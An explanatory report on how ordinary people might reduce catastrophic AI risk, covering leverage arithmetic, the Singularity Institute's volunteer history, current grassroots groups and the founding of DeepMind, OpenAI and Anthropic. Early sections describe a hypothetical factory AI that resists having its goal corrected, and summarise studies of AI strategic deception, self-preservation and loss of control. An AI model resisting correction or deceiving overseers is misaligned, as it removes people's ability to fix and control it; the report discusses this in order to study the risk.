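# What a member of the public can do to make advanced AI safer, beyond donating to existing organisations

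## What the question means and how to judge an answer

AI safety is the field of research and public policy that tries to keep artificial intelligence from doing serious harm. The gravest such harm is that very capable AI escapes human control and causes a catastrophe, which could include human extinction. In this report, "AI risk" means only that danger. Most of the people who work on it do so for a living, at AI companies, universities, nonprofits and government institutes, but many others share the worry. A member of the public here means someone who has no job at an AI company, no fortune and no public office, but does have some spare hours, a vote, a little money and perhaps a trade or profession. The usual advice is to give the money to a charity. Whether the person's time, vote and skills can also do any good is a harder question, and people have asked it for more than twenty years.

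### Friendly AI and AI risk

Eliezer Yudkowsky, a self-taught American writer on AI, helped found the nonprofit Singularity Institute in 2000. Its cause was what he called Friendly AI. An introductory article, *What is Friendly AI?* (2001), describes this as an AI whose actions are, on the whole, good for humans and humanity. Yudkowsky (2001), in *Creating Friendly AI 1.0*, applied the term to any system that can make real-world plans in pursuit of goals, including systems far above human level.

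Yudkowsky used "friendly" to mean having good goals, not being obedient. He thought it prudent to assume that nobody could control such a system by force, so its makers would have to give it good goals from the start and build it to accept correction where those goals were wrong. The introductory article illustrates a failure to accept correction with an AI in a car factory whose fixed, final goal is to paint cars green. When the factory switches to red, the AI resists the change without any malice, because a later version of itself that painted cars red would do worse by its current goal. Most work on this problem is now called AI alignment or AI safety.

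Experts disagree about how likely the catastrophe is. The *International AI Safety Report 2026*, published that February, defines loss of control as one or more general-purpose systems operating outside anyone's control, with control extremely costly or impossible to regain. Some experts consider this implausible, while others take even extinction seriously. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* also includes a slower route, in which people passively cede control without any system seizing it.

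Uuk, Koivula and colleagues (2026), in *Assessing the Empirical Evidence for Loss of Control from Agentic General-Purpose AI*, rated 19 studies of properties such as strategic deception and self-preservation, and judged loss of control "weakly plausible", which is a grade for the evidence rather than a probability. None of the 19 studies scored high on whether its results would carry over from the laboratory to real use. The systems studied date from mid-2025 or earlier and are far less capable than newer ones, so the grade gives little comfort. Uuk and colleagues advise against both dismissal and short-term alarm.

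### Muehlhauser's three kinds of work

In 2012 Luke Muehlhauser, then head of the Singularity Institute, wrote a short guide for people who kept asking how they could reduce existential risk from AI, meaning the risk that AI wipes out humanity or permanently ruins its prospects. He sorted the possible work into three kinds.

Meta-work gathers money, skills and a community, which will be useful whatever the right plan turns out to be. One of his examples was Vladimir Nesov, who spent several years mostly improving his mathematics before taking up research full time. Strategy work aims to find out what should be done. Some strategy tasks were small enough for the institute's volunteers, such as finding stories in which a wish goes wrong so that a researcher could use a vivid one in a paper. Direct work addresses the problem itself through technical research or politics, as when a citizen petitions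 the government to regulate AI development.

Muehlhauser leaned towards strategy because he thought the field knew too little to be confident of any direct measure. His list of direct measures supports that view, as it shows informed people disagreeing over whether to regulate AI and whether to speed it up or stop it altogether.

He also warned that, judging by the people around the institute, someone who does only meta-work for a while has a good chance of never doing anything else. He suggested that such people meanwhile give a small sum, say $15 a month, to strategy or direct work. This was his impression of one circle, and he gave no figures to support it. But the hazard is real, because skills and savings do nothing to make AI safer until someone uses them for that purpose.

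In 2012 Muehlhauser knew of no group pushing to regulate or ban the development of human-level AI. Such groups now compete for volunteers. Humans in Control, which Vael Gates founded in January 2026, wants a verifiable international agreement not to build AI that people cannot control. The campaign group PauseAI asks visitors to its *Take action* page to post on social media, sign petitions and win over journalists. The task it ranks highest is convincing one person in their government to work towards a global pause. A person with a free evening therefore has plenty of direct work to choose from, and needs some way to compare options such as signing a petition and talking to someone in government.

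### Leverage

The careers charity 80,000 Hours counts leverage among four factors for comparing careers, next to the problem, the solution and personal fit. For a single act by a single person, leverage is how much one more hour (or dollar) can be expected to change an outcome that matters. Since most such acts work through a group, it comes out as a product:

leverage = (P × s × V) ÷ h

P is the chance that the group, including the new participant, changes the outcome. The share of that chance due to the new participant is s, so P × s is how much the chance rises when that person joins. V is the size of the change, and h is the number of hours spent. If P, s or V is zero, so is the leverage. V depends on how likely a person thinks the catastrophe is. Someone who thinks it half as likely as a friend does should halve V for every action aimed at it, which doesn't change how those actions rank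 against each other.

An action can be worthwhile even if its chance of making a difference is very small. The philosopher Derek Parfit (1981) considered a single vote in a US presidential election, with a chance of about 1 in 100 million of deciding the result. He multiplied that chance by the number of Americans and by the average benefit to each of having the better president, then subtracted the trouble of voting. There were about 230 million Americans at the time, so the expected benefit of the vote was roughly 2.3 times the benefit to one average person. If that benefit is more than trivial, it outweighs the trouble of voting.

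The number to use for s is the marginal effect, the difference that one more person makes. It is easy to use the average effect by mistake, which is what a group achieved divided by its number of members. *EA Concept*, an introductory page from effective altruism (a movement that tries to work out how to do the most good with limited means), illustrates the difference with water and diamonds. Water is worth more than diamonds on average, since people die without it, but another gallon is worth little to someone with a tap. According to Effective Altruism Concepts' *Thinking at the margin*, the marginal effect is usually lower than the average, because later contributions tend to add less than earlier ones, though it can also be higher.

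The marginal effect depends on what everyone else is already doing, so advice about it becomes outdated. *EAs forgot what marginal means*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, gives the example of people who used to advise newcomers to keep quiet about AI safety while they worked their way up in government. That was perhaps sensible when few people had heard of AI safety, but it makes much less sense now that the public has.

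### One more letter

Suppose a legislator will support an AI safety bill only if she receives enough letters, and nobody outside her office knows how many that is. The numbers below are invented. A member of the public is writing to her, and so are 400 other people. A letter takes half an hour to write, and this person thinks her support is worth 5,000 hours of ordinary volunteer work.

If the threshold is equally likely to be any number from 1 to 1,000, then 401 letters have a 40.1% chance of being enough, against 40% for 400. The extra letter matters only if the threshold is exactly 401. In 400 cases out of 1,000 she would have backed the bill without it, and in 599 she refuses in spite of it. So the letter does nothing 999 times in 1,000. But the one remaining case is worth 5,000 hours, which makes the letter worth 5 hours on average for half an hour's work, a leverage of 10. The result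 changes a good deal with what the writer knows:

| Where the threshold may lie | Chance that 401 letters are enough | Average effect per letter | Effect of the extra letter | Leverage |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 to 1,000 | 40.1% | 0.1 points | 0.1 points | 10 |
| 351 to 450 | 51% | 0.13 points | 1 point | 100 |
| 1 to 200 | 100% | 0.25 points | none | 0 |
| 2,001 to 3,000 | 0% | none | none | 0 |

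In the third row, the campaign is certain to succeed and the average letter appears more effective than in any other row, but an additional letter would achieve nothing.

The philosopher Shelly Kagan (2011) considers a shopper who wonders whether buying one chicken matters. If the butcher orders a new crate of 25 whenever 25 have sold, a shopper who doesn't know the count has a 1 in 25 chance of causing 25 more chickens to be raised, or one chicken per purchase on average. Kagan adds that a person doesn't have to be the last to act to make the difference, which is also true of writing letters. If exactly the necessary number of letters arrives, every writer made the difference, because the effort would have failed had any one of them not written, but no single writer did if one extra letter arrives.

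Letters are less favourable than chickens in one respect. Crate size doesn't change a shopper's expected effect, because a bigger crate means a smaller chance of triggering a bigger order. But a legislator has only one vote however many letters it takes to win it, so a higher threshold lowers a letter's chance of being decisive without increasing the effect of winning the vote. If the threshold could lie anywhere up to 2,000 letters instead of 1,000, a letter's leverage drops from 10 to 5.

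A more basic objection is that people often know enough to rule out their own act triggering a large effect. Budolfson (2018), in *The inefficacy objection to consequentialism*, imagines a man who prints 20,000 T-shirts a month, always sells between 14,000 and 16,000, and would print more only if sales passed 18,000. One more purchase has practically no chance of making him print more. Brian Hedden, in *Consequentialism and Collective Action*, replies that this kind of slack only moves the thresholds further apart, and that in a world market not even industry experts know where they lie, so a purchase still has a small chance of a large effect. He grants that voting is different, because people know from polls roughly how close a race is.

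A letter-writer seems closer to the voter than to the shopper. Legislators give speeches, sign bills and answer questions at meetings, so anyone can look up whether a particular legislator has already made up her mind. Spending ten minutes on this may be more useful than the letter itself, because it can move the writer from the first row of the table to the second, or show that the letter should go to someone else.

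### Symbolic and counterproductive action

A symbolic action expresses concern about the danger but has little expected effect on it. The third-row letter is symbolic. The first-row letter will almost certainly change nothing, but it isn't symbolic because it has a small chance of a large effect. An act that looks symbolic can also matter through its effect on other people. A letter that sways nobody in office may still prompt a neighbour to volunteer, and Kagan allows that such influence can be decisive. In that case, the result to count is the neighbour's volunteering.

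An act is counterproductive if the person means it to reduce the danger but it increases the danger, which makes V negative in the formula. Suppose the letter-writer thinks the bill has a 70% chance of helping and a 30% chance of doing an equal amount of harm. V then falls from 5,000 hours to 2,000, and the leverage in the first row falls from 10 to 4. If the chance of helping is 50%, both are zero. Below 50%, each extra letter does harm on average, so a more effective campaign does more harm.

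In 2001 Yudkowsky predicted that if the public came to disapprove of AI, the most likely cause would be panic, which would make unworkable policies more likely to pass. People who sense a threat, he wrote, feel a need "to do something, anything, even if it's the wrong thing". He thought that attempting a ban would give the lead to countries or factions that cared less about safety. He recommended "selective support", which meant choosing the technology one wants, in his case Friendly AI, and helping it arrive first. This appealed to him because it could start producing benefits without its supporters first reaching some threshold of political power.

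That recommendation suited an institute that was asking for support, and his case against regulation relied on a hopeful guess that the most advanced projects would have the researchers best able to handle the danger. His forecast about the public doesn't depend on either, and it can now be checked against polls. By autumn 2026, most Americans told pollsters they feared AI.

The *International AI Safety Report 2026* describes an "evidence dilemma" in which governments that act on thin evidence may adopt useless or harmful policies, but governments that wait may leave society exposed. A citizen deciding whether to press a government to act faces the same dilemma, and waiting for certainty does not avoid it.

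Three questions decide what an action is worth.

- What does one more participant add? The answer is the marginal effect. The size of a crowd, or the success of a campaign, does not supply it.
- What would have happened anyway? This is the counterfactual. A legislator may have meant to back the bill before any letters came, and a volunteer may fill a place that someone equally able would have taken. P should include only the outcomes that would not have come about without the group.
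- Does the result bear on the danger itself? A campaign can win outright and leave AI risk where it was; a law that made companies label AI-generated pictures would be an example. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* offers a usable test. Active loss of control needs systems that are able to undermine human control, that tend to use that ability, and that people have deployed where they have the access to do harm. A result that changes none of these may be worth having for other reasons, but it does little to stop a system from escaping control.

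## Volunteering for the Singularity Institute and its successors

In the spring of 2004 the Singularity Institute was looking for donors to match $10,000 in gifts so that it could keep paying Yudkowsky a subsistence salary. It could afford very few staff, and unpaid supporters did much of its work. They met in an online chat room every Sunday evening to plan. Tyler Emerson (2004), who had become executive director that March, thanked nine of them by name for two months of help in *The SIAI Voice*, the institute's first bulletin. Emerson gave special praise to Christian Rovner, a volunteer, for making progress eight weeks in a row.

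### From a film website to a task list

Emerson's most urgent request that May was for help with a website called "3 Laws Unsafe". The film *I, Robot*, due out on 16 July, drew on Isaac Asimov's stories about robots that must not harm people, must obey them and must protect themselves, in that order of priority. The institute wanted to persuade filmgoers that such rules would not make a real AI safe. It needed designers to build the site, writers to fill it, and promoters to raise its search ranking for phrases related to the film.

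The site opened on time. In the press release *Singularity Institute Announces "3 Laws Unsafe" Campaign*, Emerson (2004) promised articles by several authors, a blog, weekly polls, a newsletter and a reading list. Boing Boing (2004), a popular blog, carried the announcement, and the technology news site Slashdot put it at the top of Rob Carr's film review, *I, Robot Hits the Theaters*, which drew 639 comments.

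That was a lot of attention for so small an organisation, but judging by the comments, the site had little to teach those readers. Several already knew that Asimov wrote his stories to explore how the laws go wrong. Others argued that no programmer could implement such laws. One mentioned the site only to complain that it ignored the fact that Asimov's robots had the laws wired into their brains. A website about fictional robots could reduce AI risk only by drawing in people who would later help in other ways, and how many it drew in is unknown.

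From June 2009 the institute also brought volunteers to live and work with its staff in California. In *Be a Visiting Fellow at the Singularity Institute*, the Singularity Institute (2010) offered stays of one week to three months, with flights, room and board paid. It wanted people who could start projects without being told what to do, people who tended to win mathematics competitions, and people looking for a long-term career that might reduce existential risk. The institute argued that so few people were working on the problem that one more could plausibly "tip the balance".

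That July, the institute also invited supporters who couldn't spare weeks at a time to volunteer. Its post is now titled *MIRI Call for Volunteers* because the institute renamed itself the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) in 2013. The institute asked for people to proofread publications, make online videos, translate web pages, help at its annual conference and hold monthly dinner parties to win new supporters. Volunteers needed basic English, the ability to finish tasks reliably with little supervision, and a willingness to meet deadlines or give notice if they would miss them.

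Volunteers proved hard to rely on. Muehlhauser had been asking them to contact him so that he could give each of them a task, but this took too much of his time, as Yudkowsky had warned him it would. He blamed mainly volunteers who agreed to a task and then didn't do it, and he put the odds that a volunteer would do an agreed task at "very low". In September 2011, writing as lukeprog, he instead listed about ten tasks for anyone to take in *Useful Things Volunteers Can Do Right Now*, a post on the discussion site LessWrong. This is one man's experience, and he published no count, but he had good reason to want the original arrangement to work.

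### Why volunteers seldom finished

Giving a task away costs time whether or not anyone does it. Let d be the time a staff member would need to do the task, a the time needed to explain and assign it, c the time needed to check the finished work, and p the chance that the volunteer finishes. The staff time saved, on average, is

time saved = p × (d − c) − a

In an invented example, a researcher could do a task himself in three hours, or spend half an hour explaining it to a volunteer and another half hour checking the result if the volunteer finishes. He breaks even if one volunteer in five finishes. If only one in ten does, he loses an average of 15 minutes per assignment and would do better to turn down every offer.

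Posting a list greatly reduces the time it takes to offer each task to volunteers. If writing up ten tasks takes an hour, each one takes six minutes, and the list is worth posting even if people finish only one task in 25. A public list is therefore a sensible way to use unreliable helpers, and it doesn't require them to promise anything. The drawback is that nobody in particular has agreed to do the work.

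Volunteers drop out easily because doing so has almost no consequences for them. An employee who ignores an assignment may lose a job, but a volunteer risks at most slight embarrassment in front of someone they know only by email. Volunteers can also agree to a task in a moment, but then have to fit the work around everything else they do in the following weeks.

Many tasks also need more context than an outsider has. One item on Muehlhauser's list was a picture or short animation to illustrate an intelligence explosion, the idea that an AI might improve itself faster and faster. A commenter asked what it should convey, and to whom. Muehlhauser had to spend time writing an explanation, but the reply was that pictures alone probably couldn't convey it, and he still had no picture.

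The best tasks for volunteers are ones that a stranger can understand from one sentence and whose results anyone can check. Searches are a good example. Muehlhauser split several off from his research, such as finding out how much the US government had spent on machine ethics and who had received the money. Readers visibly completed a more modest search in the comments, for a free tool to back up his Google documents. One reader found three methods, and Muehlhauser got one working, but it had stopped working by July 2012.

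Translation went more slowly. One reader offered to translate the institute's list of frequently asked questions into German if someone competent would check it, and another volunteered to proofread. In late October someone was still asking for help. Another commenter pointed out that a commercial service would do a good translation for about $1,200, so the volunteer's work was worth at most that much to the institute. A person who needed 60 hours for it would be saving the institute $20 an hour, and a well-paid supporter could do more by working extra hours and donating the pay.

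Muehlhauser expected most of the tasks to remain undone without help, since he needed his own time for writing papers and promoting the conference. A volunteer who finished one could therefore be fairly sure of having made a difference, though usually a small one, because Muehlhauser had put off these tasks to do work he thought mattered more. Some were only remotely connected with AI. One was to show five women fashion photographs of three people and record which pictures they preferred.

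By the same arithmetic, with half an hour each for explaining and checking, a volunteer who completes nine tasks in ten saves the researcher an hour and three-quarters per task, even though the average volunteer takes more of his time than they save. The staff can't tell at the start which volunteers will be reliable. A newcomer can help them by choosing something small, finishing it before asking for more, and saying early if they won't finish.

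### Recruitment

Volunteers who finish a task also show the staff that they are reliable, which may have been worth more to the institute than the task. Michael Anissimov had volunteered for two years when the institute made him advocacy director in April 2004, to represent it at conferences and write for the public. He was one of the nine people Emerson thanked that spring, as was a Tommy McCabe. Six years later a Thomas McCabe, presumably the same person, was handling proposals from new volunteers at an institute email address.

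Two out of nine is a high rate, but it is weak evidence of an ordinary volunteer's chances. Emerson was thanking people who had already shown that they would do the work, and nobody counted those who came to a Sunday meeting or two and then stopped coming. The institute was also so small that a persistent helper stood out, and it was openly looking for staff among its supporters. In the same bulletin, it invited people with skills in software and cognitive science to join the team that would build a Friendly AI. That team then had two confirmed members, one of them Yudkowsky.

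The best evidence on the fellowships comes from a February 2011 interview in which Holden Karnofsky of the charity evaluator GiveWell questioned Jasen Murray, who ran the programme, and others at the institute. According to Karnofsky's notes (2011), which the institute's staff corrected, the programme had served many purposes but was mostly "a way to bring interesting people to interact with us for a few months". It cost about $15,000 a month, when the whole institute spent around $500,000 a year. The staff said it had almost paid for itself in donations.

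So the institute valued the fellowships chiefly for the people they brought in. The fellows researched decision theory and how to model friendliness in an AI, but the staff didn't cite any finished result to justify the cost. The claim about donations is harder to assess, because some of those donors might have given anyway, and the staff were estimating from memory for an evaluator whose good opinion they wanted.

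Recruitment was probably the main result of the volunteer work too, though the evidence for this is thinner. The institute addressed its 2010 call partly to people who had applied for a fellowship or couldn't get away for one, and the dinner parties were a way of finding supporters. Present-day training programmes for AI safety careers openly aim to recruit people, which the institute did partly by accident.

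A recruit reduces AI risk only if the work they are recruited for does, and the institute's record is discouraging. In May 2004 Emerson reported that the design for the institute's own AI was nearly complete, although much theory about making it friendly remained to be done. Nearly seven years later the staff told Karnofsky that they were still trying to lay the groundwork for such a project. He accepted that an unfriendly AI could wipe out humanity, but his intuition was that the institute's work would not help prevent this, and he saw few achievements he would call impressive. He added that he knew little about AI research and that his intuitions should not count for much.

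His doubts apply more to the institute's plan than to the people who spent time there. Those who learned about the problem there could use that knowledge elsewhere. One former fellow, commenting on the 2010 invitation, reported understanding the field afterwards "rather than just guessing". Such gains could be large, but they are hard to attribute to the hours any one volunteer worked.

### Unpaid work since 2023

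Much of what organisers now ask of the public would have looked odd on a 2011 list of volunteer tasks. In *Feel powerless about AI risk?*, written for 80,000 Hours, Rob Wiblin (2026) suggests that people tell friends and colleagues about their worries, post their views online and contact their elected representatives. Nobody has to assign or check these tasks, which mostly removes the supervisory work that defeated Muehlhauser. An organisation also can't pay for them as it can for a translation, because their value depends on an ordinary person choosing to speak. However, nobody can tell who has done them, and they give a newcomer no track record to show a future employer.

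AISafety.info is closer to the old kind of volunteering. Rob Miles, who makes videos about AI risk, started this question-and-answer website on the subject with a team of volunteers. For a writing weekend in June 2023, the site pointed people to a list of questions that nobody had started on, a style guide and finished articles to imitate. Writers with a question of their own could first check that it would fit the site. This deals with the problem of context about as well as anything can, since most of the explaining is done once, in writing, for everybody.

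Volunteering didn't remove the need for money. AISafety.info's *AI Safety Info Distillation Fellowship* offered up to five people $2,500 a month for three months of full-time editing, and told volunteers that unpaid contributions would help their applications for later rounds. When the site opened quietly that October, volunteers were still developing its software, and a planned redesign had no one to lead it.

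The project later ran short of money. It reported on its fundraising page, under the name Stampy's AI Safety Info, that a "skeleton crew" was running it on $6,000 a month, half the usual sum. By February 2026, an appeal for $40,000 had raised $375 from five supporters. Anyone who wants to write for such a site should first ask whether anyone will still be there to edit and publish their work.

AISafety.com, a separate site that lists resources for people in the field, runs on about $100,000 a year. It has many volunteers and 1.25 paid staff, according to its *About us* page. Its list of *Volunteer projects* marks several as "seeking owner", including a network of refuges meant to withstand global catastrophes, so the site evidently has more project ideas than people willing to lead them.

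PauseAI, best known for its marches, gives volunteers more responsibility. When it published *We screened an AI safety documentary in Parliament* in late 2025, volunteers had recently formed national groups in Canada, Serbia, Romania and India, bringing the total to 15. Members can apply for microgrants to pay for a project or an event. A small grant can cover the hall hire or leaflets whose cost is a common reason for giving up, and it makes the recipient accountable for the money. Founding the first group in a country also adds more than joining a large one, provided that nobody else was about to do it.

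Humans in Control (HIC), the group that Vael Gates founded, is structured entirely around keeping volunteers from leaving. It asks people to give time regularly and to take responsibility for a team or a programme. Under what it calls a "snowflake" model, paid staff train volunteer leaders, who recruit and lead teams of their own. The leaders might organise talks in their town or start a group on a campus. HIC asked volunteers across the country to give a presentation on AI risks on 14 November 2026.

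This arrangement spreads the time spent explaining the work over more hours of volunteering. If a staff member spends five hours training someone who quits after three hours of work, the training took more time than the volunteer gave. Someone who works three hours a week for six months gives 78 hours. A team leader also has a stronger reason to carry on than a volunteer who only has a researcher's email to answer, because quitting would let down people they know.

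It is not yet known whether this works. HIC has started teams and held presentations in several states, but its announcement does not give the number of volunteers, and HIC thinks it is too early to judge whether people will stay and run teams without close direction from staff. It also acknowledges that volunteers might push for policies that do nothing about loss of control, or might care about present harms such as scams and job losses without wanting to organise around the larger danger. It relies on training and clear messages to prevent this.

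The timetable is another difficulty. In the near term, HIC aims to make the winner of the 2028 presidential election more likely to act on AI early in 2029. Gates handed over the running of the group in August 2026 to Jon Warnow, a co-founder of the climate campaign 350.org. That November, in *AI safety grassroots work needs funding and volunteers*, Gates (2026) judged that the time left to slow AI down is probably short and that more money for such groups would be useful within weeks rather than months. As a founder, Gates is sympathetic to this kind of work, but a short timeline counts against HIC's own plan as much as it supports the appeal. HIC also backs efforts to get safeguards from the present Congress and administration, and a volunteer who expects dangerous systems before 2029 would do better to ask to help with those.

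## How warnings about AI helped to start AI companies

One reader commented on Muehlhauser's 2012 guide that an obvious thing to do was to promote safety ideas among AI researchers and investors. The reader thought this would take only ordinary skills, such as networking and persuasion, and that "almost no bad" could come of it. Another reader replied that researchers tend to expect the AI they build to be both safe and powerful. If someone told them it would be dangerous and very powerful, they might believe only the "very powerful" part, because it fitted what they already thought. Even if half of them came to see the danger, the other half might just work harder, and that might not be a net gain.

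As with the letter about a bill that might do harm, an even split between researchers who become more careful and those who only work harder cancels out only if the good and the harm are the same size. If each researcher who only works harder does three times as much harm as each careful one does good, the campaign does more good than harm only if it persuades more than three-quarters of the researchers. One researcher who starts a company can also matter more than hundreds who don't.

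Others also favoured persuasion. *Safety Culture and the Marginal Effect of a Dollar*, a post on LessWrong, argued that the best protection was to convince as many AI researchers as possible to think about safety, so that whoever made a breakthrough would handle it carefully. *Raising safety-consciousness among AGI researchers*, a plan from 2012, recommended talking to leading scientists in artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that can do anything a human brain can.

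One of the scientists it named was Shane Legg. He had little need for the conversation, because he had already spoken candidly about the risks of AI in a 2011 interview with LessWrong, according to NZEDGE's *In the Head of AI Scientist Shane Legg*. By then he had also co-founded a company to build AGI.

### DeepMind

That company was DeepMind. In 2010 Legg and his co-founders, Demis Hassabis and Mustafa Suleyman, were looking for money when few people were interested in AI. Legg took Hassabis to the Singularity Summit, the annual conference for which the Singularity Institute was seeking volunteers that summer. Hassabis gave a talk there, listed in DeepMind's podcast notes as "A systems neuroscience approach to building AGI" (DeepMind, 2019).

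At the conference, Legg introduced Hassabis to Yudkowsky, who introduced both men to the investor Peter Thiel, according to *Book Review*, a Substack post about *The Infinity Machine*, Sebastian Mallaby's history of DeepMind. *Ego, fear and money* (Metz, Weise and colleagues, 2023), a New York Times report based on more than 80 interviews, also credits Yudkowsky with the introduction to Thiel. Hassabis had prepared for a year to meet Thiel and planned to win him over by talking about chess. Thiel and his firm invested £1.4 million, becoming DeepMind's first major investors.

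The institute introduced the founders to people who took the idea of building AGI seriously, and gave them a way to reach Thiel, a rich investor. They did not need a warning to give them the idea. Thiel doesn't seem to have invested out of fear either. A 2026 LessWrong post, also titled *Book review* and also about Mallaby's history, attributes his interest partly to how unfashionable AGI was. By late 2012 he had stopped investing because the company had become too expensive and, in his view, too mainstream.

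Elon Musk's investment in DeepMind is a better example of a warning that backfired, because it funded more of the research that might produce the danger he had been warned about. Around 2012 he told Hassabis over lunch that he planned to colonise Mars as a refuge from dangers on Earth. Hassabis replied that this would work as long as superintelligent machines didn't follow people there. Musk had not thought of that, and according to Metz and colleagues he soon invested in DeepMind to be closer to the technology.

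Concern about safety did influence the founders' choice of buyer. When Google and Facebook both wanted to buy the company, the founders insisted that nobody use its technology for military purposes and that an independent board oversee any AGI. Facebook offered the founders more money but refused these conditions, so they sold to Google for $650 million.

### OpenAI

The founding of OpenAI is unusually well documented because Musk later sued the company and its head, Sam Altman, and the lawsuit made many of their private emails public. The emails are in a LessWrong compilation, *OpenAI Email Archives (from Musk v. Altman and OpenAI blog)*. A jury rejected Musk's claims in May 2026 (Tabios, 2026, *Jury rejects Elon Musk’s lawsuit against OpenAI and Sam Altman*).

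On 25 May 2015 Altman, who then ran the start-up incubator Y Combinator, wrote to Musk that he had been wondering whether anyone could stop humanity from developing AI, and thought the answer was "almost definitely not". He therefore thought it would be good for "someone other than Google to do it first", and suggested a "Manhattan Project for AI". Musk replied within two hours that this was probably worth a conversation.

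By 24 June Altman had a plan for a laboratory where seven to ten people would start work on the first general AI, with safety as "a first-class requirement". A board of five would decide how to use the technology for the good of the world. Altman had also been preparing a letter about regulation, but he now proposed to hold it back until the laboratory was under way. Musk replied, "Agree on all".

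Musk and Altman had agreed on the outline of a laboratory before the quarrel often described as the origin of OpenAI. At Musk's birthday party in July 2015, he and Larry Page, then the head of Google, argued over whether AI would destroy humanity, and Page called him a "specieist" for favouring humans over digital life. Metz and colleagues place the dinner that led to OpenAI a few weeks later. The quarrel may have hardened Musk's resolve.

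Competition with DeepMind affected OpenAI from the start. In November Musk wanted to announce $1 billion in funding, because $100 million would sound hopeless next to what Google and Facebook were spending. On the day of the launch in December, Altman heard that DeepMind was about to make his researchers large counteroffers, and OpenAI raised each founding team member's salary by $100,000. Musk wrote the following February that DeepMind was causing him "extreme mental stress". Greg Brockman and Ilya Sutskever, two of OpenAI's founders, said he was worried that Hassabis "could create an AGI dictatorship", according to Transformer's *New OpenAI emails reveal a long history of mistrust*.

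In January 2016, someone whose name is redacted in the court papers warned Musk that the founders' plan to give AI away to everyone would not solve the safety problem and might increase the danger. Sutskever replied, and Musk agreed, that it would make sense to become less open as they got closer to building AI, but that sharing everything was the right strategy for now, partly because it helped with recruitment.

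The reader who urged caution in 2012 was right about the result but mostly wrong about the reason. Judging by what they wrote to each other, Altman and Musk believed that AI would be very powerful, that it could be dangerous, and that nobody could stop it. A person who believes all of this and has the means may well conclude that the responsible thing is to build it first.

Fear was probably not their only motive. Altman was asking Musk for help, so he had reason to stress whatever worried Musk. According to the LessWrong *Book review*, Musk had tried to buy DeepMind in early 2014 and resented being turned down. The review also points out that he used to object to a big corporation controlling AI and has since merged his own AI company into one. Still, the two men wrote these emails privately at the time, so the emails are better evidence of what they thought than anything they have told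 reporters since.

### Anthropic

Anthropic's founders came from OpenAI. Dario Amodei, a researcher with ties to the effective altruism movement, led OpenAI's work on GPT-3, a large language model released in 2020. He thought a $1 billion deal with Microsoft was making OpenAI too commercial. Five people told Metz and colleagues that Amodei and others tried to persuade the board to remove Altman, and left after they failed. In 2021 about 15 engineers and scientists set up Anthropic to build AI under very tight controls. Within about two years the company had accepted $4 billion from Amazon and $2 billion from Google.

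The founders had already been building large language models and would probably have gone on doing so somewhere, so their departure added a competitor more than it added researchers. A new competitor can still speed up AI development, because companies watch each other. According to Mallaby, OpenAI rushed to release ChatGPT in late 2022 because of a false rumour that Anthropic was about to release a similar product, which it had already built. "This is wartime," Hassabis told Mallaby five months later.

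Some critics within effective altruism go further, though one of them calls the case deliberately one-sided. They argue that Amodei's group had already sped up AI development while at OpenAI, by building ever larger models and publishing formulas that predict how much a model gains from more data and computing power. They say Anthropic then also competed to build more capable models, while favouring light and voluntary safeguards. A more sympathetic view is that releasing GPT-3 sped up AI without directly benefiting safety, but that the world is better off if the leading companies take the danger seriously.

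### Whether it would have happened anyway

People who warned about AI helped to start all three companies, but that doesn't prove the warnings sped up AI. Other people with money might have started the same race a little later, and an auction in the autumn of 2012 is good evidence that they would have.

Geoffrey Hinton, a professor in Toronto, and two of his students had just shown that a neural network could recognise common objects with surprising accuracy. Baidu, the Chinese internet company, offered them $12 million to join it, and Hinton invited other bids. DeepMind dropped out early, while Google, Microsoft and Baidu pushed the price up until Hinton stopped the auction at $44 million and chose Google. Metz and colleagues give no indication that fear of AI motivated any of the three large bidders.

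Facebook's behaviour supports the same conclusion. Its head, Mark Zuckerberg, rejected the warning outright, calling Musk's fears "hysterical" in 2016, but he was spending as heavily as those who accepted it. In February that year Brockman, who was working out what OpenAI had to pay, noted that Facebook was giving one researcher $800,000 a year.

In the race to build AGI, however, as distinct from hiring researchers, the founders who worried about AI seem to have been ahead of the large companies. In 2016 DeepMind's program AlphaGo beat one of the world's best players of the board game Go, about ten years earlier than most researchers had expected. Microsoft got into large language models through its deal with OpenAI. Microsoft's co-founder Bill Gates doubted in 2022 that such models could work, until Altman's team brought one to his house and it got 59 out of 60 questions right on an advanced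 biology test. Google rushed out its own chatbot only after ChatGPT appeared.

Mallaby is inclined to think a race was inevitable. His reviewer on LessWrong disagrees, because countries have agreed on treaties against the spread of nuclear weapons despite being more hostile to each other than the United States and China are now. The reviewer adds that Altman and Musk seem to have started the race for reasons that had nothing to do with China.

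Each participant can also argue that "it would have happened anyway", but the argument fails when applied to all of them together. Jaan Tallinn, a co-founder of Skype who worries about AI risk, invested in both DeepMind and Anthropic. He thinks critics are wrong that AI would have come much later without his money, but he accepts that they have a point if his choice is treated as a policy shared by similar investors. If one worried investor declines, another can step in. If every worried investor and engineer had declined in 2010, DeepMind would have had a harder start, because hardly anyone else was interested.

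### What the worried founders brought with them

Even if the warnings brought powerful AI closer, they could still have been worth it if the people who heeded them did enough for safety. As a rough illustration with invented numbers, suppose 100 safety researchers would have had 20 years to work before dangerous AI arrived, a total of 2,000 researcher-years. If the warnings cut the time to 15 years, 134 researchers could do the same amount of work. AI companies with worried founders could supply an increase of that size by hiring people for safety research, testing their models and publishing the results for rivals to use.

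But more researchers can't always make up for lost time. Passing a law or negotiating a treaty takes years however many researchers there are, and some research may too, if each step depends on the one before. On the other hand, some safety research is only possible once there are powerful models to study, which favours the companies that build them. The overall effect on safety depends on which of these matters more, and nobody has measured that.

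The founders' attempts to restrain their own companies have mostly gone badly. DeepMind's safety board first met in August 2015 at Musk's rocket company, with Musk present. OpenAI launched four months later. Mallaby reports that Hassabis felt double-crossed, believing that Musk and another guest had used what they heard at the meeting. In 2023 OpenAI's board tried to remove Altman because it no longer trusted him, but gave in after five days of pressure from investors and staff. In its review of Mallaby's book, the Indian news site The Wire includes that board and DeepMind's health review panel in a series of failed experiments in governing AI.

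The founders' public warnings are harder to judge. In May 2023 dozens of technology leaders signed a statement that AI could pose a risk of extinction. An opinion piece in Fortune (2024) complained that none of them appeared to have slowed down since. At an event in June 2026, Hassabis was still warning of a "race to the bottom" among AI companies and asking for "smart regulation" (Stanford Graduate School of Business, 2026). He has also proposed that outside bodies test the most advanced systems, and Jack Clark of Anthropic welcomed the idea.

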